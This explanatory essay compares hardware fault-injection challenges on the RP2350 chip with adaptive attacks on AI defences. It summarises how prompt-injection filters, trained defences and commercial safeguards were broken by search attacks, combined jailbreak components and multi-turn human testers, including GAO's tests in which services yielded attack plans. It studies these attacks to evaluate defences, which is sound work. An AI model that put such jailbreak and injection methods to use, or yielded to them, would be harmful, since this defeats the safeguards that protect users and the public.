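IOActive imaged the memory with a focused ion beam, an instrument that laboratories use to find out why chips fail, instead of injecting faults. Engineers had widely assumed that this kind of memory was very hard to read. The image shows only whether at least one bit in each pair of neighbouring bits is 1. That is enough to read a key if each of its bits is paired with a bit known to be 0, as when the key sits in an otherwise empty page of memory.

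Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost)" demonstrated extraction, and paid the full prize anyway. The rules had asked entrants to make the chip run unsigned software and use that access to read the secret, but IOActive never did this. Even with such a simple goal, somebody had to decide what counted as success. Paying was sensible because a working secure boot doesn't help a customer whose key has leaked.

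Hextree's attack needed two precisely timed electromagnetic pulses in one run, which could leave a page of memory unlocked. It worked fairly reliably. Saß and colleagues had already shown on other chips that the difficulty of causing several faults is a weak defence.

Hextree also measured how well individual defences worked, whereas the contest entries only proved that there were ways in. Designers can use such measurements to decide which parts to improve. At their highest sensitivity, the detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to make an attack feasible with some effort. Electromagnetic pulses could disturb one small area of the chip without setting off the detectors. An attacker could also measure the coprocessor's random delays from outside the chip.

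IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* notes that a tester can record the detectors' output without letting them reset the chip. This makes such measurements easier, because the tester can study the detectors on their own. IOActive also questions whether four detectors are enough against faults confined to a small area.

Others could check at least one of the contest results. Hextree's *The RP2350 Hacking Challenge* describes a later board, given out at DEF CON, on which people could recreate Cullen's power glitch.

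Raspberry Pi wrote that it had "revised downward" its estimates of how well its glitch detection works, how hard it is to cause several faults reliably when the timing is uncertain, and "the cost and complexity of laser fault injection". In later guidance, it warned customers that the detectors cannot catch every glitch and are less effective at slow clock speeds, including while the boot ROM runs.

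The same guidance advises customers not to use the coprocessor's random delays, because in practice they can make an attack easier to time. Boone and Khan, among others, had recommended such delays as a defence, and they may still help on other chips.

All five breaks require physical access to the chip, so none lets an attacker take over a device across a network, which many owners worry about most. Cullen's and Courdesses's attacks also change the chip irreversibly, according to Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) in *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix*.

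### The repair

In July 2025, Raspberry Pi released A4, a corrected version of the original A2 chip. To avoid redesigning the whole chip, the engineers changed only some of the layers of wiring that connect its circuits. Those layers also contain the boot ROM's program, so the engineers could correct it at the same time. They also added defences against attacks nobody had found yet. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists the fixes, and the table shows them alongside what owners of the original chip can do.

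| Break | Method | Workaround on A2 chips | Fixed in A4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | Supply voltage | None | Yes |
| Muench | Supply voltage | Disable one way of restarting | Yes |
| Courdesses | Laser | None | Yes |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Disable the USB boot loader | Yes |
| IOActive | Ion-beam imaging | Store secrets in a different form | No |

The workaround for IOActive's attack is to store each secret bit together with its opposite, as either 01 or 10. Both pairs contain a 1, so the image looks the same whatever the secret is. Raspberry Pi also recommends giving every device its own key, so that an attacker who destroys one chip to read it learns nothing about the others. Both measures change how customers use the memory, but the weakness in the memory itself remains.

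Raspberry Pi stopped making A2 chips and withdrew the unsold ones from distributors. It could not change the wiring in chips that customers already had. By then it had sold more than half a million Pico 2 and Pico 2 W boards, and other companies had put the chip into their own products. Owners of A2 chips can block Hextree's attack, but only by giving up software updates over USB. Raspberry Pi had no workaround for Cullen's and Courdesses's attacks.

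The company also had about 30,000 chips of an intermediate version, A3, with only some of the fixes. It decided to use them in its own Pico boards rather than sell them separately. The version is printed on each chip, but one reader worried that people ordering online would not know which version they would get.

In September 2026, in a test that Raspberry Pi had not organised, Ledger's security team read the same kind of secret from a repaired chip, the A4. Ledger is the wallet maker whose researchers had broken the DS28C36. The team had set up its own chip as the 2024 challenge prescribed, with the detectors at their highest sensitivity. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) explains that the permanent ban on debugging has an override that only trusted software is supposed to set. The researchers set it with a laser. The secret's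 last protection was a temporary lock that the challenge software applies after each start, and the researchers halted the chip before that happened.

Ledger's attack went through a part of the chip that none of the five earlier breaks had used, and it did not undo any of the A4 repairs. Those repairs may be sound, but they covered only the weaknesses that people had found by the end of 2024.

The bench cost about $250,000, a figure that also appears in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026), a paper on the same attack. In *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350*, written for the news site Hackaday, Tyler August (2026) found it impressive that a simple microcontroller should take so much effort. Nobody has shown that the attack needs all of this laboratory's equipment, so the repair may not have raised the cost of a break from a hobbyist's budget to a quarter of a million dollars. Raspberry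 Pi had already overestimated the cost of a laser attack once.

### Removing a layer to test the rest

Together with the A4 chip, Raspberry Pi launched a second challenge, on side-channel attacks, in which the attacker measures signals that the chip gives off. The chip can decrypt software that its owner stores in a separate memory, using a routine based on the AES encryption standard. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the numbers it is processing. In power analysis, one type of side-channel attack, the attacker records this consumption over hundreds of thousands or millions of runs and looks for patterns that depend on the secret key. Unlike fault injection, power analysis does not require the attacker to make the chip err, but Raspberry Pi's way of testing the defence applies to both.

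*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2025) offered $20,000 to the first person or team to recover enough of the key to make decryption practical. Entrants could use any side channel and any version of the chip. They could not image the memory or use the glitches already known from the earlier challenge, either of which might have exposed the key without revealing anything about the AES routine. Raspberry Pi published the routine's code with a detailed report on how it had been hardened. It also removed some checks against fault injection to make the measurements easier.

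The routine has two main protections. One is secret sharing, which splits each sensitive value into random parts. Take a single bit k of the key. The chip's owner picks three random bits a, b and c, and calculates a fourth:

d = k ⊕ a ⊕ b ⊕ c.

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If k is 1 and the random bits are 0, 1 and 1, then d is 1. Combining d and the three random bits with ⊕ gives k again, but any three of these four parts are random whatever k is, so an attacker who can measure only three learns nothing about k.

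The other protection is randomisation. The routine shuffles the order of its operations and varies their timing, so an attacker cannot easily tell which operation a given point in a recording belongs to. If an operation can happen at any of 16 moments, a measurement at one of those moments catches it in only about one run in 16, and the other 15 runs add noise.

The challenge was to last three months. When nobody had won by then, Raspberry Pi extended the deadline to the end of 2025 and said that several teams were making progress. After almost six months there was still no winner, and the company announced in its update to *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* that it had switched off the randomisation. Anyone who could break the routine without randomisation would win the same prize.

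The change made both possible outcomes more informative. With both protections on, a failed attack did not show which of them had stopped it. The secret sharing might have been weak, with the shuffling hiding the weakness until someone found a way to undo the shuffling. With the shuffling off, a successful attack would expose that weakness while the full product still had another protection in place. A failed attack would be stronger evidence that the secret sharing worked than any number of failures against the complete routine. Raspberry Pi said it hoped the sharing alone would be enough.

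Breaking the reduced version would not prove that the product is insecure, because the product still has the randomisation. If the reduced version withstands attack, the complete system may still be insecure, because an extra layer sometimes does harm, as the coprocessor's random delays show. Testers therefore need to attack the complete system as well as its parts.

Raspberry Pi also disclosed that its own tests could tell a key of all zeros from one of all ones, so the routine does leak something. It had not managed to use this leak to significantly narrow the search for an unknown key. The company asked people to report partial leaks even if they had no complete attack. Without such a request, the organisers of a contest that rewards only complete breaks would never hear about partial leaks.

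The lack of a winner is hard to interpret without knowing how many capable people tried. One reader commented that the prize was far too low to attract people with the necessary skills. The prize is small compared with the cost of Ledger's bench, although researchers also have other reasons to break a well-known chip.

Raspberry Pi moved the deadline to 30 April 2026 and then to 31 October 2026. By early December no announcement of a winner or a final result had turned up, so it is unknown whether the secret sharing alone withstood attack.

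## Published AI defences under attacks designed against them

AI researchers have tested one another's defences in a similar way since at least 2017. They study how a published defence works, then build an adaptive attack against it. The practice began with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Changing an image's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, can make a classifier mistake one object for another.

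Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier and defeated all of them. One detector caught 98.5 per cent of the altered images when the attacker did not know about it. When the researchers aimed their attack at the detector as well, every attempt succeeded, with only about 10 per cent more change to the images.

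*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defences from papers accepted at one machine-learning conference. Seven worked by disrupting the gradient, a calculation attackers use to find pixel changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. Images that could fool the classifier still existed, just as a weakness in the RP2350's secret sharing could exist behind its shuffling, and the team found other ways to reach them. It broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Because the team included every paper from the conference that met its criteria, seven out of nine is a real failure rate. Nobody seems to have produced one for chips. The rate excludes two defences that had mathematical proofs.

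By 2020 the designers of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using simpler attacks than the designers had used. Many designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one has to be fitted to its target. They contacted the designers before publishing, and all but one team, which never answered, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

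### Twelve defences for language models

When the field turned to language models, testing slipped back. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, wrote that adaptive testing was in a worse state than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. They chose twelve defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add wording to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a text optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
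- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) change the model itself by training it on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) look for attacks in the text going in or out.
- Secret-knowledge defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading a suspicious text. MELON runs an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises the alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs.

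Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. These rates usually came from replaying a fixed set of known attacks. Some came from a general-purpose attack program, run on a small budget and not adjusted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. Gradient-based attacks, which they tried only on RPO, use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. In the second kind, language models learn from a score how to write better attacks, and the team gave them the description of each defence. In the search attack, a language model proposes new versions of a text, a program tries them on the defended system, and the most promising go into the next round, for up to 800 queries. For the human attacks, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, the same sum that Raspberry Pi offered for its chip. They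 could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but the organisers did not tell them that a defence might be present.

The table gives the results for seven defences against prompt injection, all protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests took place in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where software checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows the share of users' own tasks that the agent completed.

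| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The remaining five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time in AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Trained attackers succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. The team checked the successes by hand because its automated attackers sometimes learned to score highly without breaking the defence.

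PIGuard resisted attacks best on this model, but the agent completed barely half as many of its users' tasks with PIGuard on as with it off. A company that sells an assistant would probably find that unacceptable.

The results also depend on the model behind the defence. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, even with no defence added. Testing a filter on GPT-5 Mini with that attack would therefore have given a perfect result even if the filter did nothing. The search attack succeeded 75 per cent of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, and between 47 and 81 per cent of the time with one of the seven defences.

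MELON was easier to defeat when the attacker knew how it worked. On Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, the search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time even though the attacker knew nothing about the second run. Once the attacker had MELON's paper and code, the figure rose to 95 per cent. Secrecy is weak protection when anyone can read the design in a published paper, and security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows it.

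People and the search attack both tried the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. People broke all 29, and the search attack broke 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, because a combination counted as broken if any participant broke it, while the search had a single run. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search. The group therefore beat one automated run, but it is much less clear that a typical expert would.

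The competition also recorded how often individual attempts worked. Participants eventually broke MELON, but in one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4 per cent of submissions succeeded with MELON, compared with 11.1 per cent without it. The success rate rose with PromptGuard in several cases, probably because participants put different amounts of skill and effort into different tasks.

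### A list of old attacks as a fault model

These failures have much the same cause as those in Moro's experiments, where the proof covered a skipped instruction but the pulses also turned instructions into other instructions. The language-model defences covered the attacks in a collection, and the attackers wrote new ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most defences against prompt injection check whether a text looks like a known attack. Because the attacker controls the text, they can keep the same goal and change whatever the defence checks.

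MELON's design contained a different kind of mistake. It relied on nobody writing an injection with the second run in mind, much as NXP assumed that nobody would manage several faults in one run. Both assumptions about the attacker's limits failed as soon as somebody set out to overcome those limits.

A chip designer writes down the fault model, so a reader can see that it doesn't cover three skipped instructions. Papers on AI defences rarely present their list of old attacks as an assumption. If a paper reports that 1 per cent of the attacks in a standard collection succeed, that figure seems to measure the strength of the defence, but it may only reflect how much the defence's training had in common with the collection.

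### No grid to sweep

Language-model testers cannot copy the way chip testers search for a weakness. A pulse on Moro's bench had a strength and a moment, and the equipment could step through every combination in five hours. Text has no such dials. Suppose a model's vocabulary contains 100,000 word pieces. The number of possible texts only 20 pieces long is then

100,000^20 = 10^100.

A tester can try only a tiny fraction of these. One well-known gradient-based attack optimises a text of that length over 500 steps, with 512 queries in each. That is 256,000 queries, about fourteen times as many as in Moro's sweep. The attack produces at best one text that works, whereas the sweep showed when the instruction was vulnerable.

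A chip tester can also use results at one setting to predict results at nearby settings. In Moro's experiments, the kind of fault depended on the timing of the pulse, so results at one moment were a fair guide to results a fraction of a nanosecond later. Nasr and colleagues point out that a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on a language model. A thousand failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that the next one will fail.

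Physics also limits a pulse to upsetting the part of the chip it reaches, while it lasts, and designers can measure how often it does so. No comparable law limits the effect of an input to a language model. The input can describe a completely new task, and the model is designed to carry out tasks described in words.

Image researchers had a substitute for such a law. The usual rule, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Position*, let an attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Success was also easy to score, since the model's label was either right or wrong. Everyone could attack the same bounded problem and compare results, but the field has not solved it in ten years. Jailbreak research has no such bound, and success is harder to score because somebody has to decide whether an answer is harmful. For prompt injection, the score is often clear, since the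 agent either sent the attacker's email or did not, but the range of possible attacks is as open as it is for jailbreaks.

Rando and colleagues want researchers seeking scientific understanding to define narrower problems that they can study rigorously. They also present the opposing view that the pixel rule was always artificial and the field has finally turned to the problem real attackers pose. Both points seem right. A bounded problem, such as attacks limited to a short text at the start of a request, would give AI researchers something like a fault model, and a single counterexample could then refute a claim. But a defence that passed could still fail against longer texts.

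### How far the results reach

The twelve defences are not a random sample. Most came from research papers or were openly available filters, and Model Armor was the only proprietary product. The team tested each defence alone, whereas companies usually combine several. The team writes that its attacks also got through combinations of filters, but it gives no figures for them.

The test conditions favoured the attackers. The search attack received the filters' own confidence scores, which an outsider might never see. The team also set no tight limit on computing power, because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how much effort that would take. The loose limit matters less because many attacks succeeded with few queries. The team ran the search attack on four models, with each of the seven defences and with none. In all but one of these 32 combinations, half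 of the successful attacks needed fewer than 100 queries.

The attacker's budget matters more against stronger models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 per cent at the full budget.

The evidence also calls for caution because most of it comes from one circle of researchers. Nicholas Carlini took part in all four studies, three on images and one on language models, and Florian Tramèr took part in two. This makes replication by others valuable. An earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), broke eight defences against prompt injection, each with a success rate above 50 per cent.

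He and colleagues re-tested seven of the twelve defences on two small open models. For each defence, they compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent on one model and by 11.5 percentage points on the other. PIGuard, the most resistant filter in the earlier study, gave no protection on the first model. The six adaptive attacks succeeded 33.8 per cent of the time on average with PIGuard and 32.1 per cent with no defence.

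These rates are far below those Nasr and colleagues reported. The small models probably explain part of the difference, since the search attack on the first model succeeded only 57.5 per cent of the time even without a defence. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks may also be somewhat inflated. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks, which are resource-intensive, ran on 40 cases the researchers chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them.

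MetaSecAlign's failure has been the easiest to reproduce. In *SecOPD* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time, while a trained attacker succeeded 94 per cent of the time, almost as often as against an undefended model. *SecPO* (2026) reports success rates between 85 and 95 per cent for three adaptive attacks. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), even simple attacks without optimisation succeed more than 40 per cent of the time on some unfamiliar kinds of data. All three papers propose a rival defence, so their authors had a reason to make MetaSecAlign look weak. But He and colleagues, who also proposed a rival, found average success rates of only 12.5 and 5 per cent on their two models. The size of the failure evidently depends on the model, the cases and the attacker.

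The designers of the twelve defences do not appear to have replied publicly. Adaptive testing has also spread unevenly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes it as still limited in scope for defences of web-browsing agents.

### Defences that have held up so far

Two of the nine image defences from 2018 survived the re-test. Both used adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images altered by an attack program. In the version by Madry and colleagues, the program keeps looking for altered images that the current classifier gets wrong. Under attack, this classifier still labelled 47 per cent of a standard set of small images correctly. Athalye and colleagues could often fool it, but they found nothing that contradicted its designers' modest claim, which covered only changes up to a stated size.

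Several defences from 2026 apply this idea to language models. They train the model on attacks invented by a program, whereas MetaSecAlign used ready-made ones. When He and colleagues first tried this, their attacking program kept repeating two kinds of attack that worked. The resulting model did worse against one unfamiliar family of attacks, which succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time instead of 25.7. They then rewarded the attacker for variety and trained the agent to check whether each action followed from the user's request. After that, none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 7.5 per cent of the time.

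With 40 cases, 7.5 per cent means three successful attacks, so one more or less would change the figure by 2.5 percentage points. In some of the failures, the model correctly described the injected instruction as untrustworthy but still carried it out. Results for the other new defences are similar. *SecOPD* reports 9 per cent against the trained attacker, and *SecPO* reports 7 to about 12 per cent. These are large improvements on MetaSecAlign, but the designers chose and ran the attacks on their own defences, as did most of the designers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

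Other designs limit the damage an attack can do without making the model itself more resistant. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets, using an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it held up, letting no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works here because the designer knows in advance exactly what must not get out. Nobody could write a similar check for harmful advice in general.

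Progent restricts which tools an agent may use. Its designers' adaptive attacks succeeded about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent of the time, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). In the version they attacked, a language model updates the list of permitted actions as the agent works, so an attacker can still try to mislead that model.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, goes further by separating planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the emails or web pages, has no tools, and can only return pieces of information such as a date or an address. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against a set of rules before every action. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injected instruction that fools the second model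 cannot direct the first, and can only change the information the second model returns. If the user asks the agent to send a report to an address in an email, an attacker may be able to alter the address, and the rules then have to stop the report from going there.

This makes the claim for CaMeL much more like a chip designer's. No email should be able to add a step to the plan, and one added step would prove the design wrong. The claim does not depend on listing the ways to phrase an attack, so the missing grid matters less. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completes a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) likewise describes the loss of usefulness as modest.

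Nasr and colleagues write that designs of this type suit only a limited set of tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. They also left CaMeL out of their study because it fixes the plan before the agent reads anything, so their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. Five of CaMeL's ten designers were on the team that made this decision. The reason is sound, but leaving CaMeL out meant that the twelve defences did not include the kind most likely to survive.

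CaMeL's good record in AgentDojo is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the tasks there never require the agent to decide its next step from what it reads, so the attacks have no such decision to influence. He et al. also left CaMeL out of their comparison. They argue that a fair test needs tasks that an agent can complete only by relying on untrusted material, and that current benchmarks lack such tasks.

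## Tests of safeguards on AI services in use

Unlike the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, commercial AI services combine several layers of safeguards, and an outsider who gets a refusal usually cannot tell which layer produced it. Testers therefore test the service as a whole by sending it harmful requests and examining its responses.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, used such a test to measure the cost of breaking the safeguards on four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300.

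### The price of a reliable jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) how the team arrived at these prices. The testers had black-box access to each model through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Outside specialists had reviewed half of the requests.

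The team built its attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. It tried 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations. A program picked 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

The team looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning combinations that worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a field (54 of 72). To save money, it first tried every combination on eight requests per field and continued only with those that worked on at least four.

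| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Experience made a large difference. On Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones.

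Each price in the table is the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The whole search on Grok therefore cost roughly 63 × $58, or about $3,700. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure that it works reliably, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find and confirm the first one: $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the field. By this stricter measure, jailbreaking Gemini costs more than $300 in every field, although even $581 would deter few serious attackers. Both measures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

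FAR.AI's launch statement also goes beyond its own data when it describes a $58 attack that extracted harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". In biology, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini.

### What it means that a model held

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol, FAR.AI gives a price of "more than $14,200". This was not a budget that the testers used up. They calculated it from the number of failed attacks. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, a true success rate above 3 in 1,000 is unlikely, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is only

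0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05.

The $14,200 is the estimated cost of searching for a jailbreak that rare. The estimate is the same for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any one product.

The two models therefore "held" in the sense that none of the 1,500 combinations worked on three quarters of the requests in any field. A combination that worked on two requests out of three would not have shown up in the headline figures. Timm and colleagues also left out every attack that adjusts itself to the target's replies, because such attacks take a lot of resources to run, though they acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The list of attacks the two models faced was large and varied but fixed, and fixed lists had also made the twelve research defences look strong.

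A language model judged whether each answer was harmful. People checked 600 of its judgements and found that it had missed 24 per cent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the other answers. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The rate of missed jailbreaks is unknown for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the people checked 200 answers from the two companies' earlier models and, after a second look, counted none as a jailbreak. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

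Along with the prices, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily found combination of the building blocks can reliably get dangerous help in the five fields. It is the closest thing AI services have so far to a chip designer's fault model. It specifies the kinds of attack a product should withstand and how they may be combined, and a product fails if even one universal jailbreak works. FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum, so a product that passes may still be insecure. A product that fails lacks protection that competitors already use.

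The list is much too long to test in full, and the 1,500 combinations were about 0.0015 per cent of the possible ones. A product can therefore pass the standard only provisionally, although a failure is conclusive. FAR.AI also wrote the standard itself, and the makers of the products it tested, unlike chip designers, had never promised to meet it.

FAR.AI sent the companies an uncensored version of the report before publishing. No public reply from Google or SpaceXAI has turned up, nor has a later round of results.

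### Rankings of products

FAR.AI used only harmful requests, so a service that refused everything would have shared first place. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tries to avoid this in the Safety Index it launched on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which counts for more, with the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers.

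The index draws on four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which tests whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which the company identified with help from industry partners, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, both of which also publish models. The company plans to add more sophisticated attacks later, so for now a high score is weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

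Artificial Analysis accesses proprietary models through their makers' own services, with whatever filters those include. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without filters. This is realistic, since someone who wants to misuse an open model can do the same. But it means the index compares complete services with models alone, so a service that offers an open model behind good filters may be safer than the model's score indicates.

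Gray Swan, another company that tests AI models, collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how likely a model is to break in one attempt. In November 2026 the figure for chemical weapons was 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra. Attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on the Google model and 50 on the OpenAI one. Attackers who learn from their failures may need fewer.

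The ranking of models by how well they resist attacks can also change with the kind of attack. The network equipment maker Cisco attacked 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT‑5.4 succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time with single messages and 24.7 per cent in conversations. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose less, from 2.2 to 11.2 per cent, and Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single messages.

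A model's settings also affect its safety. When Cisco switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers, the success rate of attacks in conversation fell by 45 percentage points. A buyer therefore can't rely on a ranking of Grok 4.1 Fast in one mode to judge its safety in the other.

The best and worst performers in FAR.AI's tests ranked similarly elsewhere. In August, F5 (2026), which sells security products, added Claude Fable 5 at the top of its own ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

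### Attackers who change their approach

A person who reads each reply and adjusts the next request can get further than a program that works through a list. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok undercover. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan an attack, each in under 12 hours.

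GAO used two scenarios, an explosive device and an attack on the electricity grid, and randomly assigned two services to each. It labelled the services A to D in the published results. Nobody can use the results to rank the companies, because GAO tested each service only once, used two different scenarios and didn't name the services.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the testers used ordinary customer accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten requests from public sources, which failed on all four services. They then improvised with what GAO calls common techniques, which it did not publish. GAO had planned to stop after 24 working hours without a result, but no test came close to that limit.

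The safeguards led the services to refuse requests, remove text or suspend an account, but the testers carried on until they had what they wanted. To judge the result, GAO consulted specialists, including the commander of a bomb squad, and visited places that the services had suggested. It did not build a device, and it could not verify every step. A plan counted as viable if a person could probably carry it out, whether or not the attack would succeed. GAO notes that the information was not new. The services turned it into a plan within hours, a task that GAO says would otherwise take weeks or months.

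OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT answers from the tests and that three, or less than 1 per cent, fell short of its current policy. But GAO judged what its testers had obtained by the end of a conversation, and a person can assemble a plan from many answers that each look acceptable. A filter that examines one answer at a time could therefore score above 99 per cent on OpenAI's measure and still fail GAO's.

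The safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT failed in GAO's tests but withstood FAR.AI's. These results are compatible because GAO's testers needed one usable plan and could spend hours getting it, while FAR.AI's program needed a fixed trick that would work on 54 of 72 different requests. GAO also tested consumer products in the spring, and all four companies say their products have changed since then.

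### Public trials and expert hours

Anthropic ran the best-known public trials of a single safeguard in late 2024 and early 2025. The safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters that Anthropic trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In the first trial, by Anthropic's count, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for one jailbreak that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused many harmless requests.

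In February 2025 Anthropic put a less restrictive version of the system online for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. As with the RP2350, an early trial without a winner was a poor guide to the result of a later one. The total hours also make the testing sound more thorough than it was. Participants averaged about 16 hours each in the first trial and 11 in the second, whereas Marius Muench needed several months to break the chip.

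Anthropic used the classifiers in a product from May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in 2026. Timm and colleagues cite this successor when they recommend monitors that read signals inside the model. Such monitors can be harder to fool than filters that see only text. Anthropic now also runs a standing programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks for cyberattacks that they find in Claude Fable 5.

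Specialists work much faster than a crowd of volunteers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to break them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, compares two models released six months apart. The experts broke the older one in 10 minutes and the newer one in seven hours. They eventually broke every system they tested.

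These figures from December 2025 seem to be the institute's latest public ones on this question, and they probably understate the best current safeguards. Davies also calls the time taken to break a safeguard a "pretty rough metric". The experts improve with practice and build better tools, so a safeguard that took them seven hours to break in 2025 might take less time today even if its developer had changed nothing.

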